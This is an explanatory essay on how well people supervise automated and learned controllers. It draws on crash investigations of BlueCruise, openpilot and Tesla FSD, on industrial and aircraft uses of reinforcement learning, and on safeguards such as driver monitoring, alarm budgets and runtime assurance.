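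In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried a sentence of four to eight years. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had removed the second employee, an accident was only a matter of time. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she was looking at, or whether an attentive supervisor would have braked in time.

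## Cars that drivers must watch while software drives

Uber paid its operator in Tempe to watch the road. Owners of cars with partial driving automation (Level 2) have the same duty without pay or training. Three such systems on American roads are Ford's BlueCruise, openpilot from the small company comma.ai, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. They differ greatly in how much of the driving is learned and how much follows rules that engineers wrote.

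### How much of the driving is learned

Ford's BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes many of the system's rules, as Ford explained them to investigators. For example, the cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, acts only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels. The software that recognises vehicles and lane markings in the camera images is probably learned, but engineers chose the thresholds that determine how the car responds to them.

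Tesla relies much more on training. In its early 2024 release notes for FSD version 12, the company wrote that a single neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Tesla trained the network on millions of video clips and later extended the approach to highways.

Comma.ai sells a $999 device that owners fix to the windscreen and connect to the car's electronics. The company calls its driving model "end-to-end", meaning that a network takes camera images and outputs the path the car should follow. Hand-written code turns that path into commands and limits them. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report on comma.ai's openpilot software, quotes the company's warning that the software restricts how hard it can brake. The network controls less in some cars, where openpilot only steers and the manufacturer's cruise control handles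 speed and braking, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) in the Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
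| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a Toyota in the left lane |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stopped cars |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or system | None | None |

In both places, the driver of another car had swerved around the obstacle shortly before.

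The cruise control behaved as Ford designed it to. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so it ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it had chosen this rule to avoid false alarms, since a car that misidentifies a sign or a bridge as a stopped vehicle may brake hard in fast traffic. Uber had given a similar reason for the one-second delay in its test car.

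Emergency braking did not help either. In Philadelphia the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 49 feet and with zero confidence. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking systems to react to a stationary car under most of the conditions present that night.

Engineers who write rules by hand can at least warn people about the limits they have built in. Ford knew that above 65 mph its cruise control stopped responding to stationary cars, but the owner's manual did not mention this limit.

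The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The evidence for this is fairly good in the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The monitoring system had warned him twice in half a minute to look at the road. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

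The evidence is weaker for the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She was also driving 27 mph over the speed limit and was probably looking at a phone. State police interviewed her at the scene, but the NTSB could not interview her or establish how well she knew BlueCruise. People also drive drunk and look at phones in ordinary cars, so it is hard to say how much the automation contributed to the crash.

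### How the monitoring failed

A driver monitoring system is supposed to catch such lapses. Ford's uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car gives a warning. It then adds sounds and vibration, and finally brakes. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He looked away from the road for four of the five seconds, yet the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Under Ford's rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. At 75 mph, the car would travel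 more than 500 feet each time the driver looked away.

Glances this short are rarely enough to recognise an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which William Horrey and Christopher Wickens introduced hazards about 2.5 seconds ahead of the car, just as drivers looked up from a display. Drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond after looking down for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after looking down for less than 1.1 seconds. They also crashed more often after looking down for the longer time, and none crashed after the shorter time. In another laboratory study, people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, about as rare as the skips on Mackworth's clock, they missed 57 per cent of the hazards.

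In the Philadelphia crash, the camera failed in a different way. Throughout the last five seconds before impact, the system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking through the windscreen. But a picture the same camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later put a man in the same posture in the same model of car and had him look at a phone held there. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking at the road. The system measures the direction of a driver's gaze but cannot detect what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

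Investigators never obtained her phone, so they could not confirm that she was using it. Ford also did not design the camera to detect impairment, and a driver who has drunk that much may face the road without noticing what is on it.

Stricter standards exist. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests for most of these weaknesses.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements, October 2025 |
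|---|---|---|
| One continuous look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

It is uncertain whether these rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver received his second warning eight seconds before impact, after looking away for at least five seconds. A three-second limit would have triggered that warning at least two seconds sooner, around the time the Honda came into view. The limit on repeated glances might have made no difference. If he had looked at the road for two seconds after the warning, the count of his time looking away would have restarted and reached only four seconds by the time of the crash.

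His reaction to the warning is a more serious problem for any such system. The warning brought his eyes back to the road, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again.

### The federal investigations of Tesla and openpilot

On 18 March 2026 the road-safety agency NHTSA opened *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an engineering analysis of Tesla's software that covers 3.2 million cars. Such an analysis can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes. By the time NHTSA upgraded it, the count had risen to nine, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more that may be related.

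The question is whether FSD detects when fog, glare or dust has degraded its cameras' view and warns the driver in time. If it does neither, the car's alerts will not reveal the failure. The driver can see the fog, and so has more evidence of a problem than the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had when their satellite signal failed. But the driver cannot judge from seeing the fog how much of it the cameras can tolerate.

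These crashes are also imperfect evidence about learned driving. In the fatal crash, a Tesla hit a pedestrian on an Arizona highway in November 2023, before Tesla had given version 12 to most customers. At least part of the investigation therefore concerns software with much more hand-written code than version 12.

In 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations with FSD engaged, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The agency had 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. A driver supervising FSD as the car approaches a red light has to judge whether it will brake late or not at all, and by the time that is clear it may be too late to stop.

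NHTSA's inquiry into openpilot is at an earlier stage. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026, after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles that killed three people and injured up to 11, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. About 30,000 devices are in use. In one crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car parked in a traffic lane with its lights flashing, killing two back-seat passengers. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers had modified. According to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), such versions bypass some of the official software's safety limits.

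An openpilot device that was switched on may not have been driving, as 汽车商业评论 points out. On a car where openpilot only steers, any failure to brake would come from the manufacturer's cruise control. NHTSA has also investigated BlueCruise separately, according to WardsAuto. Both openpilot and BlueCruise seem to have trouble with stationary vehicles, although BlueCruise follows written rules about them and openpilot relies largely on a learned model. Many driver assistance systems have had this weakness for years, so it may have more to do with sensors and the fear of false alarms than with how engineers produced the driving policy.

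### When drivers say the car was driving

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The speed limit on the street was 30 mph. The driver told police that Tesla's self-driving software (FSD) was on. In July the NTSB reported, based on preliminary findings from the car's data, that he had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*).

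The findings do not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, meant to speed up, or pressed it for some other reason. The crash is therefore not evidence of mode confusion, but it shows why investigators need the car's data as well as the driver's account.

A clearer case is Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, who had used FSD for years. He said in August 2026 that he had bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming FSD was engaged. The car drifted into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion, as Carscoops recounts in *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*.

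The opposite error is also possible, where police record an ordinary loss of control and nobody mentions the software. That month a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but Tesla's report to NHTSA lists its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). The reporting rule covers any system in use within 30 seconds of a crash, so this entry alone does not show whether the driver or the software was steering when the car left the road.

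### Attention after a month of use

Crash investigations cover only drives that ended in a crash, so researchers have also lent people cars and filmed them driving to see how ordinary drivers behave as they get used to the technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has done much of this work.

Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed 20 volunteers for four weeks, half of them in a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane. At first the Volvo drivers behaved much as they did when driving by hand. After a month with the system, they were more than twice as likely to have both hands off the wheel or to be doing something else. The size of the effect is uncertain because the group had only ten people, but several other road studies that the NTSB reviews agree on its direction. Drivers using partial automation in those studies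 looked away from the road for longer and handled phones and screens more.

In another IIHS study, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2025) lent 14 people Teslas with Autopilot, the company's simpler system, for a month. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, and on average they got a first warning for not doing so every 3.2 miles. First warnings became more frequent over the month, while warnings that escalated to a more urgent stage fell by more than half. The escalating warnings changed the drivers' behaviour, but evidently in part by teaching them how long they could ignore a warning before it escalated.

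Reagan and colleagues later compared two generations of partial automation from one manufacturer. The newer one could steer for longer without interruption, and drivers using it spent considerably more time on other activities. This is consistent with the work of Parasuraman and others, which suggests that people monitor automation less well as it improves. Apart from reliability, the design of the steering also affects attention. Drivers stay more engaged when the car lets them share the steering, although it then holds the centre of the lane less exactly.

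None of the three manufacturers' systems covered in an IIHS survey was fully self-driving, but between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the system, were comfortable treating their car as if it were. Owners who were more comfortable doing this also reported doing more non-driving activities.

These lapses matter less if the automation prevents more crashes than inattention causes. IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino (2024) compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar ones that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and found that partial automation did not lower the crash rate. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so her result is weak evidence about today's FSD.

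### Whether updates make drivers' knowledge out of date

A pilot learns an autopilot's weak spots in training, and the airline announces changes to it. A car's software may change overnight while the car is parked. If a driver has learned that the car handles one junction badly, an update may fix that problem and make the car worse at another junction.

This worry is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. No published study seems to have tested what drivers know about their car's weak spots before and after an update. NHTSA raised a related question about the cars in 2024, when it wanted to know whether Tesla's updates had changed how FSD performs in poor visibility, KQED reported. Tesla has since updated the software that detects degraded visibility, and the current investigation will examine which cars have received the new version and which can run it. Drivers of similar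 Teslas may therefore need to watch for different problems.

Drivers would probably be slow to learn the software's weak spots from experience. Guy Mangiamele, whose company tests new car technology, told reporters that a Tesla might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. Suppose the car averages one error every 1,000 miles, the owner drives 1,000 miles a month and Tesla sends a new version every month. If errors occur at random, the owner has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none before the next version arrives. If one weak spot accounts for a tenth of the errors, the owner has about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it in any one month.

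The maker of a learned policy may not be able to tell drivers much about how an update changes the car's behavior. Ford could explain a change to its 65 mph rule in one sentence. When Tesla retrains a network, its engineers can report how the new version did in their tests, but they cannot list the situations in which it will now behave differently.

Drivers may not know a system's limits even before an update changes them. The Ford owners could not learn the 65 mph rule from the manual, and a driver who had used BlueCruise for 11,000 miles might never have come across a stopped car in a fast lane. The NTSB thinks that drivers come to trust the system in conditions where it usually works well, such as on a straight road with little traffic, and the San Antonio crash happened on that kind of road.

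### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of learning

None of these comparisons can show whether a learned policy is harder to supervise than a hand-written one, because the systems differ in other ways too. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on mapped highways, while drivers can use FSD on city streets. BlueCruise has radar, whereas openpilot's own device and recent Teslas rely on cameras. The companies also monitor drivers differently, and their customers may differ.

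Crash counts are even less comparable. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported to NHTSA 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85 per cent of the national total, and Ford reported 35. But Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

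A proper test would change only the driving software and keep the car, the roads and the driver monitoring the same. Tesla came close in 2024, when it replaced its hand-written driving code with a neural network. But that year it also began to monitor drivers more with a cabin camera and less by their touch on the wheel, so a comparison of crashes before and after would reflect both changes.

### Removing the driver

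One alternative is to remove the human supervisor. Waymo runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel, and they also rely heavily on learned software. According to the company's own analyses, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo's comparison is the strongest evidence that a car can do without a watcher, but it compares the company's cars with people driving by hand, not with people supervising software. Waymo's cars also carry more sensors than a Tesla and operate in areas that the company has chosen and mapped. Remote staff still give advice when the software requests it, but they do not have to notice trouble themselves. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

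Freeways have proved harder. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from them, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing. By the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

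The case for removing the driver applies only to cars that can already drive without human help. The two Fords would still have hit the stationary cars if no one had been in the driver's seat.

### Watching the driver more closely

The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in cars that still need a supervisor. These systems would add up short glances away from the road, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or a phone, and repeat their warnings soon enough to keep the driver's eyes from straying for long. European rules already go further than American ones. Since 2024, the EU has required new models to warn distracted drivers, and in July 2026 it extended the requirement to all new cars.

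Improved warnings have had mixed results. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars and sent them software meant to keep Autopilot users attentive. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA questioned the remedy in May 2024, after 20 more crashes. The crash count means little without the distance driven, but the agency's doubts show how hard it is to tell whether such a fix has worked.

Even a perfect driver monitor can detect only where a driver is looking. In a test-track experiment, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable car that eventually failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had been told plainly about the car's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. Better cameras would probably have helped in San Antonio,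 where the driver was looking at a screen, but they can't help when a driver sees the hazard and waits for the car to respond.

The NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would limit the speed of partial automation to what the whole system can handle. Such a limit would not depend on the driver's attention. BlueCruise allows 113 mph with hands on the wheel, far above the speed at which its cruise control stops responding to stationary cars. At the posted 45 mph in Philadelphia, the driver would have had a clear view of the stopped car for up to eight seconds, and the Ford would have had less than 40 per cent of the energy it had at 72.4 mph.

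## Learned controllers in plants, power grids and aircraft

Data centres, chemical plants and test aircraft also use learned controllers, but trained staff supervise them and usually have another way to control the system. The organisations involved report good results but have published much less about how well their staff supervise the controllers.

### Three controllers and the people who supervise them

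In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling of Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand, which they said took too much effort. Two years later Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met a list of safety limits, and the local control system checked them again. Operators could switch from AI control to ordinary rules at any time.

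Google reported average savings of about 30 per cent. The networks made predictions and a separate step chose the action, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning. It does count a later trial, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In that trial, DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane cut energy use by about 9 per cent at a university cooling plant and 13 per cent at a building with shops and flats. The agent hands control back if it finds no safe action.

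It is unclear whether Google still uses the 2018 system. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives efficiency figures for 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the industry still cites Google's 2016 claim of savings of up to 40 per cent, and warns that such figures are not always comparable. Other companies have continued the work. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a team reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent in 2025 from reinforcement learning in a working data centre.

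The best-documented industrial case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers could not keep the column's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning to train a control policy on a simulator built from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators then reviewed the policy's recommendations for six months and entered the ones they accepted. In early 2022 the policy controlled the valves directly for 35 days, and nobody had to take over.

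Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS would officially adopt the policy after a field test of almost a year. By 2026 the policy had been in routine use for more than four years, and ENEOS said it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The policy works within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stay active. All of this information comes from the customer, ENEOS, and the vendor, Yokogawa, which also sponsored the 2026 article.

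The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. AI agents have flown it in mock dogfights, with safety pilots aboard who could disengage the agent. The pilots never had to do so in those dogfights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft, as Army Recognition reported. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes a later campaign in which an agent used an infrared sensor to intercept a live target 27 times over eight flights.

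| | Google cooling | ENEOS column | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Data-centre operators | Plant operators | Safety pilots aboard |
| What replaces the learned controller | Rules on site | Conventional control, with operators adjusting the valves | The safety pilots |
| Public status in 2026 | No recent statement on whether it still runs | Routine production | Test flights, with an upgrade under way |

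### What the good records leave out

These records show that the controllers worked, but they give little evidence about how well people supervised them, because there were no failures to catch. The records are also short for judging rare failures. A controller that failed once every two years on average would have about a 14 per cent chance of running for four years without one.

The ENEOS operators were wary of the policy at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls during the 35-day test from operators asking if they could stop the AI. It was working, but they were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and staff put its reliability at 100 per cent. Their confidence may be justified, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a fault.

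Skill decay is a more specific concern. A column that needs attention every 15 minutes gives its operators about 35,000 chances a year to practise, but the policy now does that work. If the operators switch it off, they return to a conventional system that cannot do this task without them, and new staff may never have done it. Neither company has reported how operators keep in practice.

### What opacity takes from the supervisor

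In principle, a hand-written controller comes with a specification. Suppose a rule closes a tank's inlet valve by 2 per cent for every centimetre that the level is above its target. If the level is 3 cm too high and the valve opens, the operator knows something is wrong before the level changes any further. A learned policy might open the valve in the same situation because doing so saved steam on cold evenings during training. The operator cannot tell whether this is a mistake until the level responds. Bainbridge thought an operator could judge only whether a computer's results looked acceptable, and the engineers of an opaque policy can often do no more than that.

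They can still specify results. For example, anyone can check that the ENEOS policy keeps the level within about 5 per cent of its target. The loss matters most where bad results appear late or are hard to reverse.

Because a learned network is opaque, it also lacks named modes. A simple network has no memory, so it always gives the same output for the same readings and strictly has no hidden modes. But small differences in the readings can make it respond very differently to two situations that a supervisor may treat as alike. Degani's method can find such mismatches only if someone can list the machine's states, and a network's inputs can vary in too many ways to list. Some networks do have memory, and can respond differently to identical readings because of what happened earlier.

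The third loss is a calculated stability margin of the kind Maxwell worked out for governors. Engineers can measure how strongly a network responds near one operating point and put that number into a condition like his. The result may not hold elsewhere. Take the steam engine whose swings die away if the strength of the governor's response is less than 6, and replace the linkage to the valve with a tiny network:

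*f*(*x*) = 4*x* + 4 max(0, *x* − 1) − 4 max(0, −*x* − 1)

Here *x* is the height of the sleeve above its steady position. Each "max" is a very common type of unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. While *x* stays between −1 and 1, the slope of the response is 4, and each swing is about half the size of the one before. Outside that range the slope is 8. By a standard approximation, swings smaller than about 2.5 units die away and larger ones grow. An engineer who tested the engine with small disturbances would find a comfortable margin of stability and no sign that larger swings would grow.

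The two thresholds in this formula are easy to find, but a network with two layers of 64 units has 128, and where each takes effect depends on all the inputs at once. Mathematical proof is still possible for some networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks with 300 units each, designed for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Such proofs are harder for large networks and cover only the properties someone thought to specify.

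### Abrupt changes without a mode to announce

The network in the engine example changes its slope suddenly, but its output still changes smoothly. A controller that chooses among separate plans can jump. Suppose a cooling system like Google's compares two plans by their predicted power use:

| Outside temperature | Two chillers | Three chillers |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 °C | 400 kW | 401 kW |
| 20.2 °C | 403 kW | 402 kW |

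A change of 0.2 °C makes the program start a third chiller. An operator sees a large action with no obvious cause, since nothing has failed and no mode has changed.

The output of a hand-written controller can also change abruptly. A thermostat switches a boiler fully on at 19.5 °C, and above a set speed, Ford's cruise control stops responding to stationary cars. But Ford's engineers, unlike those working with a learned controller, knew where the threshold was and could have printed it in the manual. An engineer can add an alarm for any large change in a learned controller's output. This would alert the operator that a third chiller is starting, but the operator still wouldn't know why, or what conditions will cause the next abrupt change.

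This argument is based on how such controllers compute. The Google and ENEOS accounts include no accidents of this kind, though they do include surprising actions that turned out well. For example, Google's system learned to make unusually cold water in winter, which saved energy.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic could reply that supervisors never understood much of what conventional controllers were doing, so they may hardly notice when a neural network replaces the code. The pilots whom Sarter and Woods studied were already asking what the automation was doing and why. The crew of Air France 447 could not have worked out from the cockpit why the stall warning kept stopping. In a refinery, conventional software may adjust several valves together by solving an optimisation problem every minute, which no operator can do mentally.

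This reply is fairly convincing about the operator on shift, but less so about the engineers who write the manuals and set the alarms, the instructors who decide what to practise, and the investigators who look for the fault after an accident. They can all use readable rules even if the operator never sees them. After the crash in Tempe, Uber could identify the rule that discarded an object's history and change it. A company that retrains a network can show that the network now passes a particular test, but it is harder to show that the fault has not moved to a situation nobody tested.

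Supervisors also had years to learn how conventional automation behaved. They have less time to get used to a learned policy if companies replace it often. ENEOS staff were refining their learned policy and already had a new version in development.

### Experiments with learned agents

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written and learned agents using a NASA multi-task test that resembles the simulator in the 1993 complacency experiment. Nineteen people tracked a target, watched gauges and warning lights, managed fuel and answered radio messages. The agent decided which task to automate at any moment.

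Each person worked for 52.5 minutes with an agent that followed written rules. In another session of the same length, about half worked with a learned agent, and the rest worked with a learned agent that kept learning during the session.

| Measure | Written rules | Learned | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge and light faults missed | 19% | 16% | 27% |
| Agreement that "the AI works reliably", from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
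| Agreement that its next action was hard to identify, from 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 61 | 56 | 65 |

Participants rated the rule-based agent about as hard to predict as the learned ones, which supports the sceptic's reply. But the participants had only 15 minutes of training, so they might have found any unfamiliar agent hard to predict.

The experiment did not measure whether people could detect the agent's faults, because the faults in the table were in the simulated equipment, and whenever the agent automated a task, the software performed it almost perfectly. By contrast, the automatic monitor in the 1993 experiment missed malfunctions that the person then had to catch.

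The measures of trust also conflict. During the session, people rated their trust in the learned agent highest, at 3.5 compared with 3.0 for the agent that used written rules. Afterwards, they gave all three agents between 3.3 and 3.4 for "I trust the AI". People rated the agent that was still learning as the most reliable, yet they missed the most equipment faults while working with it. That pattern could be due to chance, because each learned condition had only nine or ten people, but it is a good reason not to treat high trust as evidence of good supervision.

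Explanations might help supervisors more directly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) recruited 70 people online to watch videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee. The researchers had moved, blocked or removed something in the robot's kitchen, and participants had to identify the change from 16 options. Everyone saw four snapshots of the robot at work. One group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly.

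| | With the extra pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct causes, all four videos | 65% | 27% |
| Correct when an object the robot did not need was missing | 27% | 3% |
| Average time per video | 3.6 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

This is a large improvement in diagnosis, but it does not show that explanations help people detect faults, because the researchers had told everyone that the robot had gone wrong. People with the extra pictures also reported less mental workload and more trust, even though they had just watched the robot fail all four times. Higher trust is therefore an odd measure of success here. A useful explanation of an unreliable robot should perhaps lower trust in some situations and raise it in others.

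Three and a half minutes would be acceptable at a column where operators used to act every 15 minutes, but useless in a fighter. The robot's training was also so narrow that it was bound to fail in a changed kitchen, and the failures of a more capable policy may be harder to foresee.

A more direct experiment, which neither of these studies ran, would repeat the 1993 design with a learned monitor in place of the automatic one. The monitor would fail in the ways that learned monitors do, and the experiment would record where people looked and how many failures they caught.

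### An agent that can call for help

Engineers can design a controller to alert a person when it needs help, so that the person doesn't have to notice every failure. The French grid operator RTE tested this idea in 2021, in one of a series of contests on simulated power grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains the rules and the winning entries.

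The grid had 36 substations, and the simulation advanced in five-minute steps. An agent could switch lines off and on, change the connections inside a substation, or adjust power stations. It had to keep every line below its heat limit while an opponent attacked lines and others went out of service for maintenance. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The run failed if any customer or power station lost its connection.

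The agent could also raise an alarm to call a human operator. If the grid then failed, the scoring worked like this:

| What the agent did before the failure | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| Raised an alarm in good time and named the right one of three areas | Positive, and higher |
| Raised an alarm in good time but named the wrong area | Positive, but lower |
| Raised no alarm in good time | Negative |

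Without another rule, an agent could score well by raising alarms constantly. The organisers therefore gave each agent an attention budget, and each alarm used up part of it. If the budget holds three alarms and regains one every eight hours, an agent that raises three during a difficult morning may have none left for the afternoon. The budget has the same purpose as the limits on alarm rates in control rooms, but it penalises the controller's designers for false alarms during development.

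The winning entry raised an alarm when it could not find an action that would relieve an overload. The runner-up combined written rules for alarms with a neural network. The third-place team used an agent that searched through possible future moves, so it could detect some crises early. These methods work for problems that the agent's own calculations reveal, but if the agent's simulation of the grid is wrong in the same way as its policy, it will not raise an alarm.

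No human operator took part. A high score means that an agent could predict its own failures, but nobody tested whether a person could then understand the situation and save the grid in the time available. Takeovers in aircraft and cars have gone wrong at that second step. Learned agents have not clearly outperformed other methods either. A learned agent won the 2022 contest, but the second- and third-placed entries used search and optimisation without any learning.

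### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a separate monitor compares the state of the system with a defined safe range, and switches to a simple, checked fallback controller before the system can leave that range. Unlike an agent that must call for help, the learned controller does not need to recognise when it is in trouble.

Suppose a learned policy controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 100 cm. The fallback is to close the valve, which takes three minutes. Even with the valve fully open and the outlet blocked, the level cannot rise faster than 2 cm a minute. The engineer has to decide how early to switch:

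| Source of delay or error | Allowance |
|---|---|
| The monitor reads the level only once a minute | 2 cm |
| The rise slows steadily from 2 cm a minute to nothing while the valve closes | 3 cm |
| The sensor may read too low | 1 cm |

switching level = 100 − 2 − 3 − 1 = 94 cm

If these figures are right, the tank cannot overflow whatever the policy does, and proving this doesn't require understanding the network. The engineer also needs to set a lower level, say 85 cm, at which the policy may take over again. If the policy resumed at 93.9 cm, it could push the level straight back up, and the two controllers would keep alternating.

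This restores part of what operators lost when the controller became opaque. The safe range is a specification, and the margin at its edge is calculated. The machine now has two modes that matter, "learned" and "fallback", and an alarm can signal a switch between them.

For an aircraft, the boundary moves with speed and direction, because a steep dive needs more height for recovery. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with a system that continually calculates whether the aircraft could still pull up in time. It takes over at the last moment and then gives control back to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The same principle can protect an aircraft that a network is flying. In April 2026 one of two X-62A test campaigns focused on safety protocols of this sort, and ExecutiveGov reports that the aircraft followed AI commands without exceeding limits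 its users had set.

Runtime assurance leaves several jobs to people. Someone must choose the safe range, and the policy can still cause harm that the range doesn't cover. For example, the 94 cm limit doesn't keep the liquid pure. The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the level sensor sticks at 80 cm, the monitor will not detect an overflow. After a switch to the backup controller, the operator has to find the cause and decide when to let the policy resume.

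A wide range preserves more of the learned policy's advantage but leaves little time to recover. In 2018, Google kept its system within tight limits and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Operators may also stop watching the level because the monitor has always caught any problems, which is the inversion that Wiener and Curry described.

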